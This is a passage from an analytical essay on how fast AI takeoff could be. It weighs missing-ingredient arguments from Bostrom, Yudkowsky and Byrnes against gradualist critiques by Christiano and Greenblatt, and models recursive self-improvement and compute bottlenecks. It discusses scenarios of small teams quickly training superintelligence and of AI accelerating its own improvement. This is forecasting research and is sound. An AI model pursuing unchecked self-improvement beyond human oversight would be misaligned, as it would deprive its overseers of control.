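In all four cases, as Christiano describes, the new approach starts out worse, both curves are continuous, and there is data from before they cross. After they cross, a year of 4-fold improvement equals about four years of progress at the old rate, and a year of 100-fold improvement equals nearly fourteen. The 100-fold improvement would feel like a leap to most people, even though no single advance had caused it.

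Investment before the crossing makes the new approach more visible, but it can also make the crossing happen sooner. In the first row of the table, suppose investors notice the new approach after two years, when it is still about twelve times weaker than the old one. If their money raises its improvement from 4-fold to 100-fold a year, it overtakes the old approach seven months later instead of 2.4 years later. One gradualist in the discussion thought an observer could pick out the winning technology at least three years before transformative AI. That may be right, but it is an extra assumption about rates of improvement, and the behaviour of crowded fields doesn't guarantee it.

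The warning also depends on which measure of progress people watch. The critic describes a path from theoretical idea to proof of concept, then to the best laboratory results, and finally to a commercial product. Christiano said in 2021 that deep learning was still useless for virtually all tasks, although he expected it to overtake the alternatives in many important ones relatively soon. By 2021 it already had the best laboratory results in several areas. If an AI could be dangerous at the laboratory stage, before anyone has built a user interface for it or integrated it into other software, a warning from sales figures would come too late.

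Some early progress may also be private. Christiano acknowledges that a company can put twenty person-years into a project before announcing anything, so outsiders see a jump where insiders saw steady progress. In 2021, he thought such surprises were becoming rarer and smaller relative to the field. People may also be slow to recognize the importance of public progress. A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps...*, an online discussion about animal culture, argues that AGI might arrive discontinuously because humans take a long time to notice big breakthroughs, while an overhang builds up.

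## The view that a decisive idea can stay missing

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains the best-known version of the opposite view. In chapter 4 he supposes that human-level AI comes late because one key insight "long eludes programmers", who meanwhile improve everything else. When one of them finally finds it, the AI might go from below human level to radically above it without stopping in between. This scenario doesn't require neglect, since the programmers may want the insight but be unable to find it, or may not know that they lack it. The stronger versions of the view, by Yudkowsky and Byrnes, also depend on difficulty or ignorance more than on neglect, so pointing out how many people work on AI doesn't answer them.

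In the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, one participant said that a late key insight is conceivable but seems rare on a large scale. The participant added that the argument isn't specific to intelligence and could be made about any project. Another critic of Bostrom's chapter finds it grossly implausible that one insight would be enough, because AI research has made slow but steady progress for 60 years and human intelligence has so many aspects.

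Steady progress is weaker evidence against a missing ingredient than it seems. In the square-root example, performance rose by 41% a year for a decade while one of the two parts didn't improve at all. The argument that intelligence has many sides is stronger, because if it has dozens of parts of similar importance, no single part matters enough to cause a large jump.

### Two subsystems

Bostrom also describes an AI with two subsystems, one that has specialised techniques for particular problems and one that can reason about anything. At first the general subsystem's solutions are always worse, so the AI doesn't use them, and improving that subsystem makes no difference to overall performance. Once its solutions are better, the whole AI improves as fast as the general subsystem does. Recalcitrance, the difficulty of making the system smarter, then seems to drop suddenly, even though nobody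 is working harder.

Suppose the specialised subsystem stays at 1,000 while the general one starts at 1 and doubles every month. The AI's performance stays at 1,000 for ten months, then rises to about a million over the next ten.

This example explains how a takeoff could surprise people, but not why it would be fast. Bostrom's critic objects that it only describes a fast takeoff in more detail, because it assumes that the general subsystem can make enormous gains within days. Arithmetic supports this objection. To become a thousand times better in a week, the general subsystem would have to double about every 17 hours. If it had always improved at that rate, its hidden climb from 1 to 1,000 would also have taken a week. If it had climbed more slowly, something must have sped it up, and that needs explaining. A comment under *Superintelligence 6* makes the similar point that the example shows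 how people could mistake low recalcitrance for high, but not how recalcitrance would become low.

The example works better as a story about ignorance. Developers who look only at overall performance would think their work on general reasoning was achieving nothing, and would be astonished in the eleventh month. But they could avoid the surprise by testing the general subsystem separately, which seems easy.

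Bostrom also argues that takeoff could be fast because the gap between the least and most gifted humans may be tiny on the scale of all possible minds. An AI might then pass through the human range before people had time to react. The critic replies that we can't infer how long the gap would take to cross from how small it is on that scale.

### Hardware and content waiting for a use

An overhang would make the leap bigger. If an insight gave a company human-level AI on $10,000 of hardware, and the company could afford $100 million of hardware, it could run 10,000 copies, or perhaps a much larger version, as soon as it had rented the machines. Content, such as all the text on the internet, could have a similar effect.

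Bostrom's critic replies, as AI Impacts does, that developers would already be using any hardware that helped. Testing and tuning take time on large machines too, and many algorithms need redesigning before they can run on many processors at once. As for content, the critic thinks what matters is how long people take to produce a better version of the AI, which fast reading doesn't shorten. A participant in *Superintelligence 6* adds that each kind of overhang could give only one boost.

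This reply works for hardware that would have helped the old system, but less well for hardware that people bought for another purpose. The data centres that train and run LLMs are busy, so nobody is passing up profits, but a team with a much better algorithm could rent part of them or persuade an owner to switch. This kind of overhang can occur without neglect if an existing use is profitable enough to pay for the machines and a new idea can do more with them.

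A defender of Bostrom in *Superintelligence 6* gives a version of the argument that doesn't need idle resources. Computers already have advantages over brains in things like speed and memory. If an AI starts with these advantages and lags behind people only in the quality of its thinking, it will be superhuman overall as soon as that quality matches a person's. This seems right, but it leaves open how quickly the quality improves. An AI that thought nearly as well as a person and a thousand times faster would probably already be very useful.

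A fast-reading AI might also read the whole internet years before it can sort good ideas from bad ones, and only then be able to exploit what it read. One writer sympathetic to sudden takeoff imagines a similar case, in which copies of their 12-year-old self are uploaded to a computer and given 1,000 subjective years to study everything online. The writer doubts that anything useful would come of it. Copies of the same person at 19 might do much better, because they might divide the work sensibly and stay willing to rethink their approach as they learned. The writer thinks there might be a sharp jump somewhere between the two ages, but calls the idea highly speculative.

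### Precursors that fall short of a threshold

Yudkowsky accepts that every technology has precursors. His claim is that they can all be on the wrong side of a threshold. In 2008 he compared AI to a nuclear pile, an early type of reactor in which neutrons split uranium atoms and release more neutrons. Everything depends on the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, which physicists call *k*. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out, and one initial neutron leads to a total of

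1 ÷ (1 − *k*)

neutrons, including itself. That is 10 neutrons if *k* is 0.9, 100 if it is 0.99, and 1,000 if it is 0.999. If *k* is 1.001, the number grows until something stops it. The piles at 0.999 and 1.001 are almost identical, and someone who had seen only the first would have no experience of what the second does. For AI, the equivalent of *k* is how much further improvement each improvement leads to.

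But anyone who measures the right quantity can see the pile's threshold coming well in advance. As *k* approaches 1, the total goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000, and a graph of its inverse falls in a straight line towards zero. Crossing the threshold is a surprise only if nobody is measuring, or if a single change moves *k* a long way. An idea that raised *k* from 0.5 to 1.1 would be a surprise, since a pile at 0.5 only doubles the neutrons put into it. So the argument still needs a big idea. The pile is a good model of a threshold, but it is a poor model of a missing ingredient because the last addition to a real pile can be more of the same uranium.

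When Yudkowsky said in 2021 that above some sufficiently high level, things go "whooosh", Christiano asked why a group of AIs working without people would make almost no progress and then suddenly make a great deal. Christiano expects AI to get steadily better at improving AI, and to take over from human researchers when its pace matches theirs. At that point, AI and humans together would make progress about twice as fast as humans alone. Christiano argued that if AI were much faster than people when it took over, it would have taken over earlier. He later granted that there could be models in which AI moves quickly from much slower than humans to much faster, and said he had wanted Yudkowsky to give him one.

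A reader of the dialogues between Yudkowsky and Christiano suggested that Yudkowsky thinks of AGI as a steam locomotive with an important part missing. People can push it along at perhaps 1 km/h, but when somebody inserts the part, it accelerates to 100 km/h. Christiano wants to know when it will be going at 20 km/h, and the answer is when it is already under full steam and speeding up. As with the nineteen insights out of twenty, an engine with nearly all its parts may provide no power.

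Another reader replied that actual steam engines didn't develop like this. The earliest ones lacked key insights, so they were slow and wasted most of their energy, but people still used them to pump water. Savery, Newcomen and Watt each made engines much more efficient, and it was a long time before one could move its own weight. Over the decades, engines went from pumping to locomotion to driving machine tools.

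Removing a part from a finished engine can show you how the design works, but you learn little about how people developed it. Newcomen made the best of what he knew, and his engine was worth having in its own right, not a Watt engine with a part missing. The same should be true of early AGI if people develop it by making useful things and improving them.

A third reader answered on Yudkowsky's behalf that the first AGI will be pathetic next to later ones, as the first nuclear bombs were next to later bombs. But the reader argued that its effect on the world depends on the facts of computer science, and that no law of nature gives all prototypes about the same impact. This is a fair point about impact, but it gives no reason to think that those facts make a leap likely.

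One comment on *Foom & Doom 1* makes better use of the steam engine example. The commenter agrees that engineers developed the modern engine step by step from cruder machines. But someone who takes apart a modern engine and copies it piece by piece may find, depending on the order of copying, that the copy doesn't run until the last piece is in. Inventors who start from nothing need something that works at every stage, or they run out of money and patience. Copyists can keep going without a working version because they know the original works, and researchers trying to copy the brain are in the same position.

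### An algorithm that nobody has found

In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), Byrnes argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that LLMs lack, and that the human cortex proves it exists. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random connections. He argues that this algorithm can't be very complicated, because the human genome has only about 25,000 genes, which must also specify the rest of the body.

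Nobody knows how the cortex works. There are dozens of theories about what its layers do, and Byrnes points out that they contradict each other and that none has led to a simulation with practical uses. If one of them were correct and complete, people could turn it into a program that does what the cortex does, including speaking, inventing new sciences and running billion-dollar companies. So there is at least one very powerful learning algorithm that people haven't found, despite all the money and effort they have spent.

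Byrnes argues that a decisive idea can stay missing because it is hard to find, even when people are looking for it. He says people are working on the problem now, and hopes they keep failing until somebody knows how to make the result safe. He concedes that technologies with extreme profit potential rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier, though he lists a few exceptions. His main comparison is with the Riemann Hypothesis, which he says might have been proved by now if companies had spent billions on it, but not necessarily. The proof could still be simple, he argues, since many proofs that are elegant in hindsight took a lot of work to discover. He also cites causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, which he says confused people for decades until Judea Pearl and others produced a simple framework.

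These examples show that a simple idea can be hard to find, but not that finding it would cause a leap. A proof of the Riemann Hypothesis fails if one step is missing, whereas a learning algorithm with one part missing may still learn something.

Readers also questioned whether the cortex is as mysterious as Byrnes thinks. One who had worked on models of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deeper in the brain, thought that the cortex builds a predictive model of the world in roughly the way an LLM does. This reader thought that LLMs lack an equivalent of the deeper structures, and that AGI will probably be an LLM with "some extra stuff stapled" to it. Another reader cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who has written that machine learning has already uncovered many of the cortex's secrets. The same reader observed that several newer network designs match the transformer without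 substantially beating it, and took this as a sign that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Someone else replied that a shared bottleneck might equally be a fault of the whole approach.

The brain's existence proves that a compact algorithm for general intelligence is possible, but it doesn't show how far that algorithm is from existing ones. If the reader who expects an LLM to need something extra is right, the missing ingredient is an addition to a highly developed system, and the gradualist's argument applies to it unchanged.

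If Byrnes is right, much of that argument doesn't apply. Step 2 required the rest of the system to be highly developed already. Byrnes expects the new algorithm to replace LLMs and learn from scratch, so it doesn't have to be added to an already advanced AI system. It needs fast chips, programming tools and plenty to learn from, but these exist for other reasons, like the graphics processors in the two-part example. They could accumulate without anyone overlooking a key idea.

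One reader of Byrnes asked why anyone would expect people to understand the brain soon when they have found it too hard for so long. The reader saw no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm within five or ten years if LLMs fall short, and found that a relief. Byrnes guesses "probably 5 to 25 years", though he says nobody knows. He notes that deep learning was a backwater as late as 2012, and that it took only five years to get from the first LLMs in 2018 to GPT-4.

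Another commenter gave a reason why the algorithm would be found now rather than earlier. A training run that uses roughly as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime (3 × 10²³ operations, by this commenter's estimate) cost about $200,000 in 2025 and should cost around $30,000 five years later. Researchers can therefore afford many more experiments at that scale than before. If cost was the obstacle, the ingredient has been missing because it was expensive to look for, not because researchers neglected it or lacked clever ideas.

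### One gaming GPU

Byrnes thinks the new kind of AI will need "frighteningly little" computing power. He guesses that a single gaming graphics processor could train a human-level AI from scratch and run it at human speed. He bases this guess on his views about what the brain computes, which he sets out elsewhere. In support, he points out that different learning algorithms turn computation into performance at different rates, so forecasters' curves for LLMs needn't apply to other kinds of AI.

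Byrnes also says the new AI would need a thousand times less training computation than LLMs were using in 2022. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, mostly in that year, so the new AI would need at most about 2 × 10²². That is a fifteenth of the other commenter's estimate for a human lifetime. Byrnes expects researchers to use about ten H100 data-centre processors. Each can do at best about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so ten would take about 23 days at that rate. This is close to his guess that the AI would take a couple of weeks to go from knowing nothing to the level of a human adult. With a single gaming GPU, he thinks it might take many months.

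If this is correct, tens of thousands of people could train a superintelligence once the method was known and developed. One of the usual sources of warning would also be gone, because a group that trains on ten processors can carry on for years without the customers and investors that an LLM company needs to fund increasingly expensive models.

### From irrelevant to superintelligent

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes estimates that it will take 0 to 30 person-years of work to get the new kind of AI from still seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which LLMs lead to superintelligence, the same transition takes millions of person-years. A team of thirty could do thirty person-years of work in one year if they divided it perfectly. Byrnes expects the transition to take zero to two years of calendar time. At the short end, a single training run might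 pass both points within the same week. Two years would be too slow for a fast takeoff, if that means one lasting days to months.

Byrnes's estimate depends heavily on where he starts counting. He starts when the new paradigm first does something impressive that looks like a step to AGI, such as helping with AI research, opening large new markets or just being visibly intelligent. He doesn't think reaching that point will be easy, and he argues that most of the work comes before it because LLMs can already do the easier things. LLMs learn by imitating human text, which quickly makes them capable but limits them to roughly existing human knowledge. An AI that works like a brain has to reach human level by working things out for itself, and anything that could stop it from becoming superintelligent would also have stopped it from getting that far.

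Byrnes's analogy is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. He says that getting such a program to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but taking it far beyond any human took very little more. He thinks a brain-like AI would also have plenty of room to improve, because people could give it more neurons, speed it up, make it more curious than most humans are, or copy it and merge what the copies had learned. If developers got stuck, they could consult some 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, which would suddenly make sense to anyone who understood the broad outline. He calls this a "neuroscience overhang".

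None of this requires AI to improve itself. In terms of Bostrom's equation, recalcitrance falls while optimization power stays about the same. Byrnes agrees that AI would at some point become able to do excellent AI research, but he thinks the critical part would be over by then, and that its research would only shorten an already short period.

Byrnes also expects superintelligence to arrive before anyone has put the new kind of AI to much use. He thinks its developers will have little need for revenue, that engineers will do better to work on obvious improvements than to prepare the current version for customers, and that people will want to study and test the AI before selling it. Until very late, the field might look like probabilistic programming does today, which he describes as having some enthusiasts, a few niche uses and not much attention from anyone else.

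This view still involves a milder form of neglect. Many people are trying to understand the cortex, but hardly anyone would be watching the group about to succeed. That group would stay obscure only if its results stayed unimpressive until nearly the end, and the main objections to Byrnes are about whether they would.

### Weaker versions and larger clusters

Byrnes's most detailed critic is the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote several long comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He said that much of what makes LLMs work would fit in a 30-page guide. He mainly argues that the first version of the new paradigm would be inefficient and that people would make up for this with hardware. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

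Greenblatt also gives this answer to Byrnes's challenge to name something that would slow progress once the new paradigm was doing impressive things. He thinks an early version might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain to match top experts, though it would already be better than them at some tasks. He expects that reaching the brain's efficiency would then take a while, and he doubts that the neuroscience literature would let researchers close the gap all at once.

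Greenblatt also reads the history of game-playing programs differently. Programs took many years to pass through the human range in chess and Go, and imitating human players and using human rules of thumb produced Go programs that weren't that much worse than people. From published training curves, he estimates that each tenfold increase in AlphaZero's computation raised its skill by 2 to 4 standard deviations on the scale of human players. A skilled player might be 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman program 7.5 above it, a gap of 5.5. He estimates that crossing this gap would take 30 to 300 times as much computation. For AI that matches top humans in general, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. If that rate held across the whole gap, crossing it would take about 38,000 times as much computation.

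These figures don't necessarily favour a slow takeoff. If the first human-level AI is trained on ten processors, 38,000 times as much computation would take 380,000 processors, which the biggest AI companies could probably find without waiting for new factories. The less hardware the first system needs, the further people can scale it up on hardware that already exists. So a lot depends on whether they scale up the new paradigm before it reaches human level or only afterwards.

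Byrnes expects developers to make their algorithm efficient early, while it still seems irrelevant, because nobody would wait a year for training to finish if a few months' work could make training much faster. Greenblatt expects somebody to try the inefficient version on a large cluster. His view seems more likely now that companies have seen what scale did for LLMs. But someone with access to a cluster would have to notice a method that, on small machines, does nothing an LLM can't do better. A company that tries a hundred such methods at moderate scale would probably find it, though one that puts nearly all its hardware into LLMs might not.

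They also disagree about mixing the new paradigm with LLMs. Greenblatt argues that nearly any kind of AI can combine learning by imitation with learning by trial and error. Even if the brain makes little use of imitation, engineers could add an enormous amount of it and get better results sooner. Byrnes thinks adding imitation would do harm. In his example, Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, so she asks him what he means. A module that made her repeat Bob's words in similar situations would get in the way of her understanding them. Byrnes thinks predicting what Bob would say is useful, but he regards prediction as different from imitation. Greenblatt answers that the label doesn't matter. People learn a great deal from other people, and an AI with far more human data to learn from would pass through the human range more gradually.

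One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* raised an objection that doesn't depend on LLMs. The commenter argued, much as Tomasik does, that evolution must have built the brain's algorithm out of many innovations that were each useful when they appeared. If there were, say, 20, researchers who had found some of them might have an AGI that was extremely expensive to run, or one about as capable as an unskilled worker, and finding the rest could take years. The commenter admitted that one innovation might still provide most of the value.

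Byrnes replied that an AI without the essential parts wouldn't count as impressive, so its development would belong to the long period before he starts counting. The commenter accepted that there might be a lot of work before that point, but asked why there shouldn't be a lot after it as well. Byrnes's main reason for not expecting much work afterward is that he thinks intelligence has a simple core, but he and the commenter disagree about whether it does.

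Byrnes's other evidence concerns why LLMs have taken so much work. In July 2026 he added a note to the post about his later investigation of progress in LLM algorithms. He thinks it is somewhat misleading to say, as people commonly do, that a long series of small improvements has made LLMs many orders of magnitude more efficient. As far as the claim is true, he thinks it is because LLMs depend on data and computing power in a way that brain-like AI wouldn't. If he is right, the years of work that followed the 30-page guide are weak evidence of how much work the next paradigm will need. That would remove one reason to expect slow development, but it isn't a reason to expect development to take 30 person-years.

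### How likely the critics think it is

Greenblatt considers a leap possible. In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, he gave about a 3% chance to an extreme version, in which a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. The estimate assumes that no better-resourced group has built powerful AI first and that other groups aren't deliberately holding back. He called the number unstable and said he would probably go a little higher out of deference to people who disagree with him.

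He gave higher probabilities to a less dramatic event, a sudden advance worth at least two years of overall AI progress. He put the chance at perhaps 10% before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20% at any time before extremely powerful superintelligence. He thinks people in AI safety somewhat underrate this possibility. So someone can reject nearly all the details of Byrnes's scenario and still give a large jump from a new idea about a 20% chance.

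Greenblatt also thinks that events so far count modestly against the idea of a small team in a basement. Gradualists predicted that AI would attract massive investment before it became extremely powerful, and it has. He treats this as evidence of about two to one against the basement view. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely should now give the basement view 33%, and someone who had given it 90% should now give it 82%. The evidence is weak because we would expect useful LLMs to attract massive investment whether or not a different kind of AI later overtakes them, so Byrnes can accept all of it.

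### What LLMs have to do with it

In June 2025, Byrnes wrote that LLMs would never reach superintelligence, whatever data, further training or tools people gave them, and that in research they would remain a productivity aid comparable to a programming library or Google. *Foom & Doom 1* doesn't argue for these claims. Byrnes allowed that he could be wrong and thought the world would find out quite soon. Greenblatt thought it about 65% likely that, if AGI came before 2035, LLMs with further training on practical tasks would be the main route to it.

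LLMs have improved a great deal since then, and the comparison with Google is less convincing now. Byrnes's test for AGI, building a billion-dollar company without human help, is much harder than doing research tasks that people have chosen and will check. Success at those research tasks is evidence against his view but doesn't refute it.

Better LLMs also shorten the takeoff Byrnes estimates, because he counts the new paradigm as relevant only once it does impressive things that LLMs can't do. In the comments, he stresses that he expects little work between that point and superintelligence, not between nothing and superintelligence. As LLMs improve, the new paradigm has to be closer to superintelligence before he counts it, so less work remains even if the new algorithm develops no faster than before. Some of the abruptness therefore comes from his choice of starting point.

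Byrnes suggests that LLMs are to the new paradigm as the earlier Go programs were to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt points out that those earlier programs were already quite good. If the analogy holds, LLMs will be doing a substantial share of human work before the new paradigm overtakes them, and the new paradigm will then need a year or two and vast computing resources to beat the best humans. Byrnes calls the analogy imperfect, and his best guess is still that the world won't be wildly different from that of 2025 when the new paradigm arrives. He doubts that LLMs would discover it by themselves, but he isn't sure he would even care if they did, since his concern is with what happens after it is found.

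## The view that a fast takeoff needs no missing ingredient

Byrnes's takeoff would happen even if AI never did any research. Other forecasters expect a fast takeoff because AI will do more and more of the work of improving AI, until progress becomes very steep. In Bostrom's equation, this raises optimization power, and recalcitrance doesn't have to fall. No single advance causes a break in the trend. If takeoff can happen this way, a fast one doesn't require a neglected ingredient, even if a sudden leap does.

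### How automation makes progress steeper

Suppose AI research consists of many tasks, all necessary. If AI does a share *s* of the tasks instantly and people divide their working hours among the rest, research goes 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) times as fast as with people alone.

| Share of tasks that AI does | Speed of research |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
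| 99% | 100 times |

Raising the share of tasks that AI does from 20% to 21% speeds up research by about 1%, while raising it from 98% to 99% doubles the speed. Developers could add automation in tiny steps, without a breakthrough, and the pace would still rise sharply near the end. In 2023 Davidson guessed that automating 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research would make it about 1.3 times as fast, and automating 40% about 1.8 times, which is close to what the formula gives.

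Once AI does everything, the formula no longer applies, and forecasters use a number called *r* instead. Software efficiency is the capability that developers get from a given amount of computation. If each doubling of cumulative research effort yields *r* doublings of software efficiency, then

software efficiency ∝ (cumulative research effort)^*r*

With fixed hardware, every doubling of efficiency lets the same machines run twice as many AI researchers. But the next doubling also takes more work than the last, by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes

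2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2

times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, keeps a steady pace if *r* is exactly 1, and slows down if *r* is below 1.

If *r* is 2, the second doubling takes 1.41 times as much work as the first. Twice as many researchers do it, so they finish in 0.71 times as long. If *r* is 0.5, the second doubling takes four times as much work, and twice as many researchers need twice as long. Suppose the first doubling takes a year:

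| Doubling of software efficiency | *r* = 2 | *r* = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 24 months |
| Third | 6 months | 48 months |
| Total | 26.5 months | 84 months |

If the first column continued, the first eight doublings would take a little over three years, and all later doublings combined would take less than three months. Efficiency would become infinite after 41 months, so the model must fail before then. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this kind of growth. They mostly study a weaker condition, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress without additional people or chips.

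The model leaves out a lot. Better software makes AI researchers smarter as well as more numerous, which would speed up progress. Other omitted factors would slow it down. Experiments need computing power, training runs take time, and a million researchers would duplicate much of each other's work. Software efficiency also has some limit, and *r* could fall as the easy improvements run out.

The speed of a takeoff depends on more than whether *r* is above 1. If *r* is 1.2, the pace of progress doubles only after efficiency has doubled six times, which takes about four and a half years if the first doubling takes one year. But if automated researchers start so fast that the first doubling takes five weeks, then even with an *r* of 0.5, the next two take ten and twenty weeks, and efficiency grows eightfold in eight months. Progress slows throughout, but the takeoff might still be fast if superintelligence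 isn't far away.

### What past progress implies about *r*

One way to estimate *r* is to divide the past growth rate of software efficiency by the past growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both to have roughly tripled every year, which puts *r* at 1, exactly on the threshold. But the estimates of software progress that they review range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year. Some cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and others cover the whole of development. If research effort tripled each year in every case, the implied values are:

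| What the estimate covers | Yearly growth in efficiency | Implied *r* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining at small scale | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Pretraining at the largest scale | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, an older estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| Whole of development, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Whole of development, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) reports a similar spread of estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges also extend below it.

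Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined the same question in a 2025 report for the research group Forethought. Cunningham and colleagues cite it among studies that find software progress doesn't keep accelerating when the number of researchers stays fixed, because past ideas don't make new ones easy enough to find. That finding doesn't settle the value of *r*, which describes what happens when better software also enlarges the workforce.

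All these estimates come from years when people did nearly all the research, so they are a poor basis for confident predictions, high or low, about what AI systems would achieve as researchers.

### Davidson's model

Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy simulates the whole process in one model. He measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations could automate the tasks profitably, and within a year if they made it a priority. The period he measures therefore starts well before AGI, whereas a fast takeoff of days to months starts at roughly human level.

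The calculation divides a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) developers need to train AGI than to train AI that can do 20% of the tasks. Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times as much, though he finds anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. With human effort alone, effective compute in the largest training run grows about threefold a year, so crossing that distance takes eight years. Modeling human investment more carefully, with more of its bottlenecks, raises this to twelve years, and adding AI's own contribution to research cuts it to five. When he varies all the uncertain inputs together, the median is about three years, with a 10% chance of less than ten months.

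The fall from twelve years to five comes mainly from the feedback loop, in a simulation where capability improves continuously with research effort. Assuming no discontinuities, Davidson put the probability of a takeoff in under one year at about 15%, and in under five years at about 60%. When he allowed for discontinuities, the probability for under one year was about 25%. He described his probabilities as "massively in flux".

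They also depend heavily on how hard AGI is to build. His median assumption was that training it with 2020 methods would take 10^36 operations. If he had assumed 10^31, he would have given about 40% to a takeoff of under one year. The gap would be smaller, and the largest training run would still be using a small fraction of the world's chips, so developers could cross much of the gap by using more of them. Spending would then produce a fast takeoff with little help from a feedback loop and no need for a missing ingredient.

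Davidson expects superintelligence within a year of AGI, mainly because AGI would increase the effort going into AI software more than tenfold, and software efficiency already doubles about once a year. If ten times the effort brought ten times the speed, efficiency would double ten times in a year, a gain of about 1,000-fold. Duplicated work and diminishing returns would reduce that gain, but even if they reduced it a lot, progress that year could still be very fast.

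Davidson assumes in his model that nothing decisive is missing. Developers reach AGI by improving and scaling up existing methods, and he treats every new idea as reducing the computation needed. He therefore shows that takeoff could be fast if AI already has all the ingredients it needs, not that it has them. A gradualist who argues that takeoff will be slow because nothing important is missing needs a separate argument that the feedback loop is weak, since any evidence for that premise also makes Davidson's assumptions more plausible.

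### Experiments need computing power

The best such argument is that researchers find out what works by training models, and adding researchers doesn't add machines to train models on. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of the research group Epoch AI that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments. A million automated researchers sharing the machines that a thousand people used might spend most of their time waiting.

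If companies spend their money efficiently, an input's share of the budget shows how much research responds to more of that input. The same paper also estimates that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. By a rough calculation from that share, doubling the workforce while computing power stays fixed raises research effort by 26%, and *r* would have to exceed 3 for progress to accelerate.

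The evidence on whether clever researchers can make up for scarce machines is inconclusive. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that past improvements in algorithms helped far more at large scale than at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

capability = (the smaller of algorithm quality and computing power) × computing power

If computing power is 100, increasing algorithm quality from 50 to 100 raises capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Increasing algorithm quality further, even to a million, adds no capability until computing power also increases.

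They also suggest a reply. Developers may have found methods that suit large scale because their hardware kept growing, which made those methods worth looking for. If AI had to improve itself on fixed hardware, it might look for ways to get more out of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do. This reply implies that small-scale methods have received less effort than they would deserve if hardware were fixed.

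Companies can also spend the revenue from better AI on more chips and data, which creates feedback loops in addition to the one through research. Several loops can together sustain an acceleration even if each is too weak to do so alone. But chip factories and power stations take years to build, so these loops probably matter more for a takeoff that lasts years than for one that lasts weeks.

### The tasks that AI can't do

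People could also hold back the loop if they are slow at the tasks left to them. If AI did 95% of research tasks instantly and never learned the rest, research would go 20 times as fast and then get no faster. The remaining tasks might be those that require what researchers call taste, the judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing.

Davidson replies that he included such bottlenecks, and automation still cut his best-guess takeoff from twelve years to five. Developers also have more reason to automate a task once it delays everything else. This reply seems right if each remaining task can be automated with ordinary effort, but if one of them needs an idea that nobody has, a fast takeoff again depends on a missing ingredient.

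This happens in a model by Cunningham and colleagues, where the cost of training an AI is the sum of the costs of two necessary processes and AI can improve only the second. If both processes start at efficiency 1, the total cost is 2. If AI then raises the efficiency of the second to 1,024, the total cost falls to just over 1, so ten doublings in one process have not quite doubled the overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt, and it stalls unless AI starts to help with the first process too.

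If somebody then finds a way to raise the first process to 1,024 as well, total cost falls 512-fold at once. The growth spurt has produced a highly developed system with one undeveloped part, which is exactly the condition for a leap. The feedback loop can therefore produce a fast takeoff without a missing ingredient, but it can also stall because of one, and then the ingredient matters more than before.

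### How strong the loop is now

Most evidence about how strong the loop is now comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff went from writing code themselves, to copying snippets from chatbots, to using agents that write entire files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic reports that its AI, Claude, now writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of its coding agent, and that code output per person has risen eightfold. Anthropic also compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the 2025 models.

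These figures are all self-reported, and none of them measures how much faster AI itself improves. Code is only one input to research, and people may write more of it when it takes less effort.

Cunningham and colleagues study the loop more directly by asking how much one generation of AI speeds up work on the next. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. In past models, each doubling of training computation added about 4.5 points, and they assume doubling software efficiency adds the same. If *r* is 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points roughly double research productivity, which works out to 15% per point.

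The observed productivity gain is about 9% per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies found no clear gain in engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic engineers have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. Over 16 points, a gain of 9% per point compounds to about fourfold, while 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

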